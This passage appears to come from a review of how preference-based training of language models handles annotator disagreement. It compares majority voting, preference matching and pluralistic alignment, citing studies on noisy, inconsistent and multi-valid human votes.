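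Reproducing disagreement can mislead users when the question is one of fact. Lightning can strike the same place twice, but suppose 70 people vote for an answer that says so and 30 vote for one that denies it. A policy that samples answers in proportion to the votes would misinform 30% of users, and none of them could tell from a single reply. Always giving the majority's answer is better here only because the majority is right. If the 70 held the misconception, sharpening the policy toward their answer would raise the error rate from 70% to nearly 100%. An answer that presents the question as unsettled would also mislead users, though it may help to mention that the misconception is common.

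Now suppose A and B are the same sentence, except that A has "begin" where B has "start". Either word serves the user, so a reply that described the disagreement would be absurd. Always choosing "begin" does no harm in any one reply, but it does over many replies, because at common values of β the best policy would hardly ever write "start". Slocum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kobak and colleagues, which found that words ChatGPT favours became far more common in academic papers after its release.

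Sampling is the best of the three options for synonyms, but the split needn't be 70/30. Those proportions come from people who had to pick one word, and many of them may have had no preference. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates disagreement from ties, in which everyone is indifferent, and a dataset without a tie option can't distinguish the two. The reference model's probabilities are a better guide than the vote because they reflect how often writers use each word in each context.

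A model can answer a contested political question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, by sampling a view in proportion to its support or by always giving the majority's view. Either way, a user who asks once hears only one side. Most people would get more from one answer that sets out both positions, the main reasons for each and roughly how much support they have. But sampling suits a researcher who wants the model to imitate survey respondents, and a user who wants help with a speech against the increase needs only that side.

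Finally, the split may come from careless annotation, with 30 people overlooking an error in B. The majority's answer is then clearly best, because sampling would pass the error on to 30% of users, and describing the disagreement would suggest a controversy that doesn't exist.

So none of the four votes makes 70/30 the right proportion for ordinary users. If people disagree because the prompt is vague, a fourth option may be the most helpful, which is to ask what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks that use a language model as judge unduly penalise such replies, because the judge picks a winner even where people disagree.

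### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways a model can reflect a range of views. Under Overton pluralism, its response covers all the reasonable answers to a question. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

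Preference matching serves only distributional pluralism. Suppose a third response, C, sets out the views in both A and B. If 80% of people prefer C to A and 90% prefer C to B, a policy that matches these preferences gives C 74% of the time, A 18% and B 8%. About a quarter of users then get a one-sided answer that most people like less. If the reference model gives all three equally often, ordinary training at β = 0.1 produces C more than 99.99% of the time. Sharpening therefore helps Overton pluralism if people like balanced answers, but hurts it if most of them prefer an answer that takes their side.

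Sorensen and colleagues likewise expect RLHF to encourage Overton pluralism only to the extent that users prefer it. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a more optimistic view that the usual training is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer replies typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training a single small model directly for Overton pluralism instead of merging the outputs of several community-specific models.

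Matching doesn't help with steerable pluralism either. A user who asks for the case for B needs that case every time, regardless of how the general population votes.

Preference votes are an indirect source even for distributional pluralism, which is defined by the answers people would themselves give. The votes record which answers people like to receive, and someone who holds view A may still vote for C. Survey counts, which Yao and colleagues used to train GDPO, measure people's own answers more directly.

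Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose the population whose opinions the model should match, and it is unclear which population is right for a general chatbot. A common opinion will also appear often in the output even if it is harmful, and randomness is a drawback where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour. Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which perspectives to allow, and broadly defined perspectives can turn into stereotypes.

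Overton pluralism can create false balance, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Overton pluralism also depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. The lightning myth is reasonable under this definition, since 30% of people in the example believe it. Sorensen and colleagues allow for further restrictions, which would need to include a rule against refuted claims to exclude the myth.

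### Sharpening as noise removal

Sharpening is most justified when one answer really is better and votes are imperfect measurements of which one. If each person independently has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of five votes is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes is right almost always. A policy that sampled the two answers 70/30 would lose this gain and be no more reliable than one random annotator. This may partly explain why quality dropped near full matching in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

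The same assumption determines how confident a developer should be that A is better. Starting from even odds, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 7/3, and each vote for B divides them by 7/3. A 70 to 30 split gives A a net lead of 40 votes, so the odds are (7/3)^40, or about 5 × 10^14 to 1. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of giving A are (7/3)^10, which a net lead of ten votes would justify. On this reading, dividing by β has the same effect as counting 1/β unanimous votes for the preferred answer, however many votes were collected. The resulting odds are too low for the pair with 100 votes and too high for a pair with one vote, which justifies odds of only 7 to 3.

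This argument holds only if annotators' errors are independent. If many annotators share a bias toward long answers, a larger sample makes the wrong result look more certain. The argument also requires a single better answer. If 30 people want B for themselves, the calculation is irrelevant to what to give them.

### Evidence that disagreement is real, and evidence that it isn't

Zhang and colleagues found that most disputes involve taste or vague prompts, which counts against treating all dissent as error. So does the strength of the preferences. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on both sides considered their choice significantly better, which would be unlikely if they barely cared. Annotators also disagreed over safety, with 20% of the disputed MultiPref cases involving two ways of refusing a request.

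A reward margin doesn't identify the cases where a model should reproduce disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every individual label. Both kinds predicted similar margins for pairs that divided annotators and pairs with high agreement. A developer who wanted to sharpen preferences only where the votes were noisy could not find those pairs by their margins.

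Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether many votes express preferences at all. They draw on a long line of survey research, starting with a 1964 study in which people gave nearly random answers when researchers asked them the same political questions months apart. They sort annotations into four types:

- non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference but answers anyway;
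- constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out;
- measurement artifacts, such as a misread task;
- genuine preferences.

One argument is that developers should find out what type of annotator responses they have before deciding how to combine them. Pluralistic methods make sense for genuine preferences, but not for non-attitudes, where the annotator has no underlying opinion to represent.

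Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who contradicted themselves in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which has ratings of chatbot replies, the same annotator's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 35.7% of 673 cases. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because it covers only seven pairs of prompts and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt really was more harmful. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points, including 17% that differed by more than 30.

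One person rated the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 contradictory ratings of identical PRISM items, 57% of them as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These percentages apply only to contradictory ratings, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

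In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise is biased towards leniency and so won't average out. But the rating scale could produce part of this pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. In that case, the filter might remove annotators with moderate views as well as careless ones. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

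If non-attitudes are common, they weaken the case for matching. If all the votes for B come from people who chose at random, a matching policy still gives B 30% of the time, even though nobody wants it.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the usual vote, that it forces a choice between answers people may find equally valid. In one of their examples, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers showed 20 Malaysian participants three responses to each prompt and let them accept any number. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts, most of which were about local social, religious or political matters.

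On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the three judges. Judges accepted more than one response in 70% of individual judgements. Chua and colleagues argue that basing the reward on a single winner discards answers with majority support. On one prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

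The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. Participants also wrote coherent reasons for accepting the discarded answers, which is better evidence that their judgements were meaningful.

Always giving the majority answer, A, does little harm to people who prefer B if they also find A acceptable. By the study's counts, participants accepted the winning response in 286 of 321 judgements, or 89%. This figure is somewhat inflated because the same votes chose the winner, but it suggests that a 70/30 forced choice can exaggerate how many people would find the majority answer unacceptable.

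### Disagreement handling and trained models

These studies examine votes rather than trained models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of handling disagreement when training models on the same human ratings. The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they differed on about 85% of them. The team used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of their outputs from 0 to 1. The label counts below are calculated from these figures.

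| Handling of disagreement | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous cases | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. The amount of data could also explain the result, since keeping every rating provides three times as many labels as majority voting and about 20 times as many as requiring unanimity.

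Averaging provides the fairest comparison with majority voting because both give each response a single label. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so dissenting ratings do contain information that a majority vote loses, but the models did not need to see the disagreement itself to benefit. Majority voting may have done badly because the team broke ties at random, which makes the method resemble picking one rater. Ties are common with three raters and five possible ratings.

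The results don't show that a model should reproduce disagreement in its answers. The researchers tested the models at temperature 0, where a model gives only its most likely output, so they could not measure how often it would express a minority view. Every model was also meant to make toxicity as low as possible, and toxicity doesn't measure whose opinions a model represents.

The experiment shows that the choice of raters matters. Men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced text that was 0.035 points less toxic than models trained on men's. Raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning still disagreed considerably with each other.

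### Data that would tell noise from opinion

Xu and colleagues give an example from a language-understanding dataset. One hundred annotators read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Of these, 82 said it follows, 17 said it might or might not, and one said the two statements contradict each other. The 17 had a defensible reading, because it is debatable how closely "electronics" corresponds to "technological advances". The one vote for contradiction may well be a slip. The counts alone can't confirm either guess, but more data could help.

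| Extra data | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's vote on the same pair, later | Random slips and non-attitudes | A mistake the person makes twice |
| The same question in other words, or with the responses in another order | Votes that depend on wording or position | Different but stable readings of the task |
| Annotator identities across many pairs | Lasting tastes and careless individuals | Disagreement peculiar to one pair |
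| Written reasons | Overlooked errors and different criteria | Reasons that people make up afterwards |
| A "tie" or "no opinion" option | Indifference | People who choose a side anyway |

Repeat votes can separate random slips from firm preferences, but they would not show that 30 people overlooked the same factual error both times. The reasons those people give might show this, for example if they praise B's accuracy. Repeat votes also would not reveal that one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, since both would vote consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect such cases, and clearer instructions to fix them. Xu and colleagues report that reasons help put a disagreement in context but don't fully separate error from legitimate variation.

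When a system must produce one output, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which publish dissents alongside a binding majority ruling. A content-moderation model, for example, could remove a post and record the case for leaving it up. This approach suits real disagreement, but it would give a misreading the same weight as a considered objection unless someone checks the reasons first.

Collecting all this for every comparison would be expensive, and Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating only a small subset. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts, so repeating one comparison for 1,000 of them would have added at most 3% to the labelling work. If a quarter of the repeated votes changed, the standard error on that rate would be about 1.4 percentage points. The developers would then know how noisy the votes were overall, but not which votes were slips.
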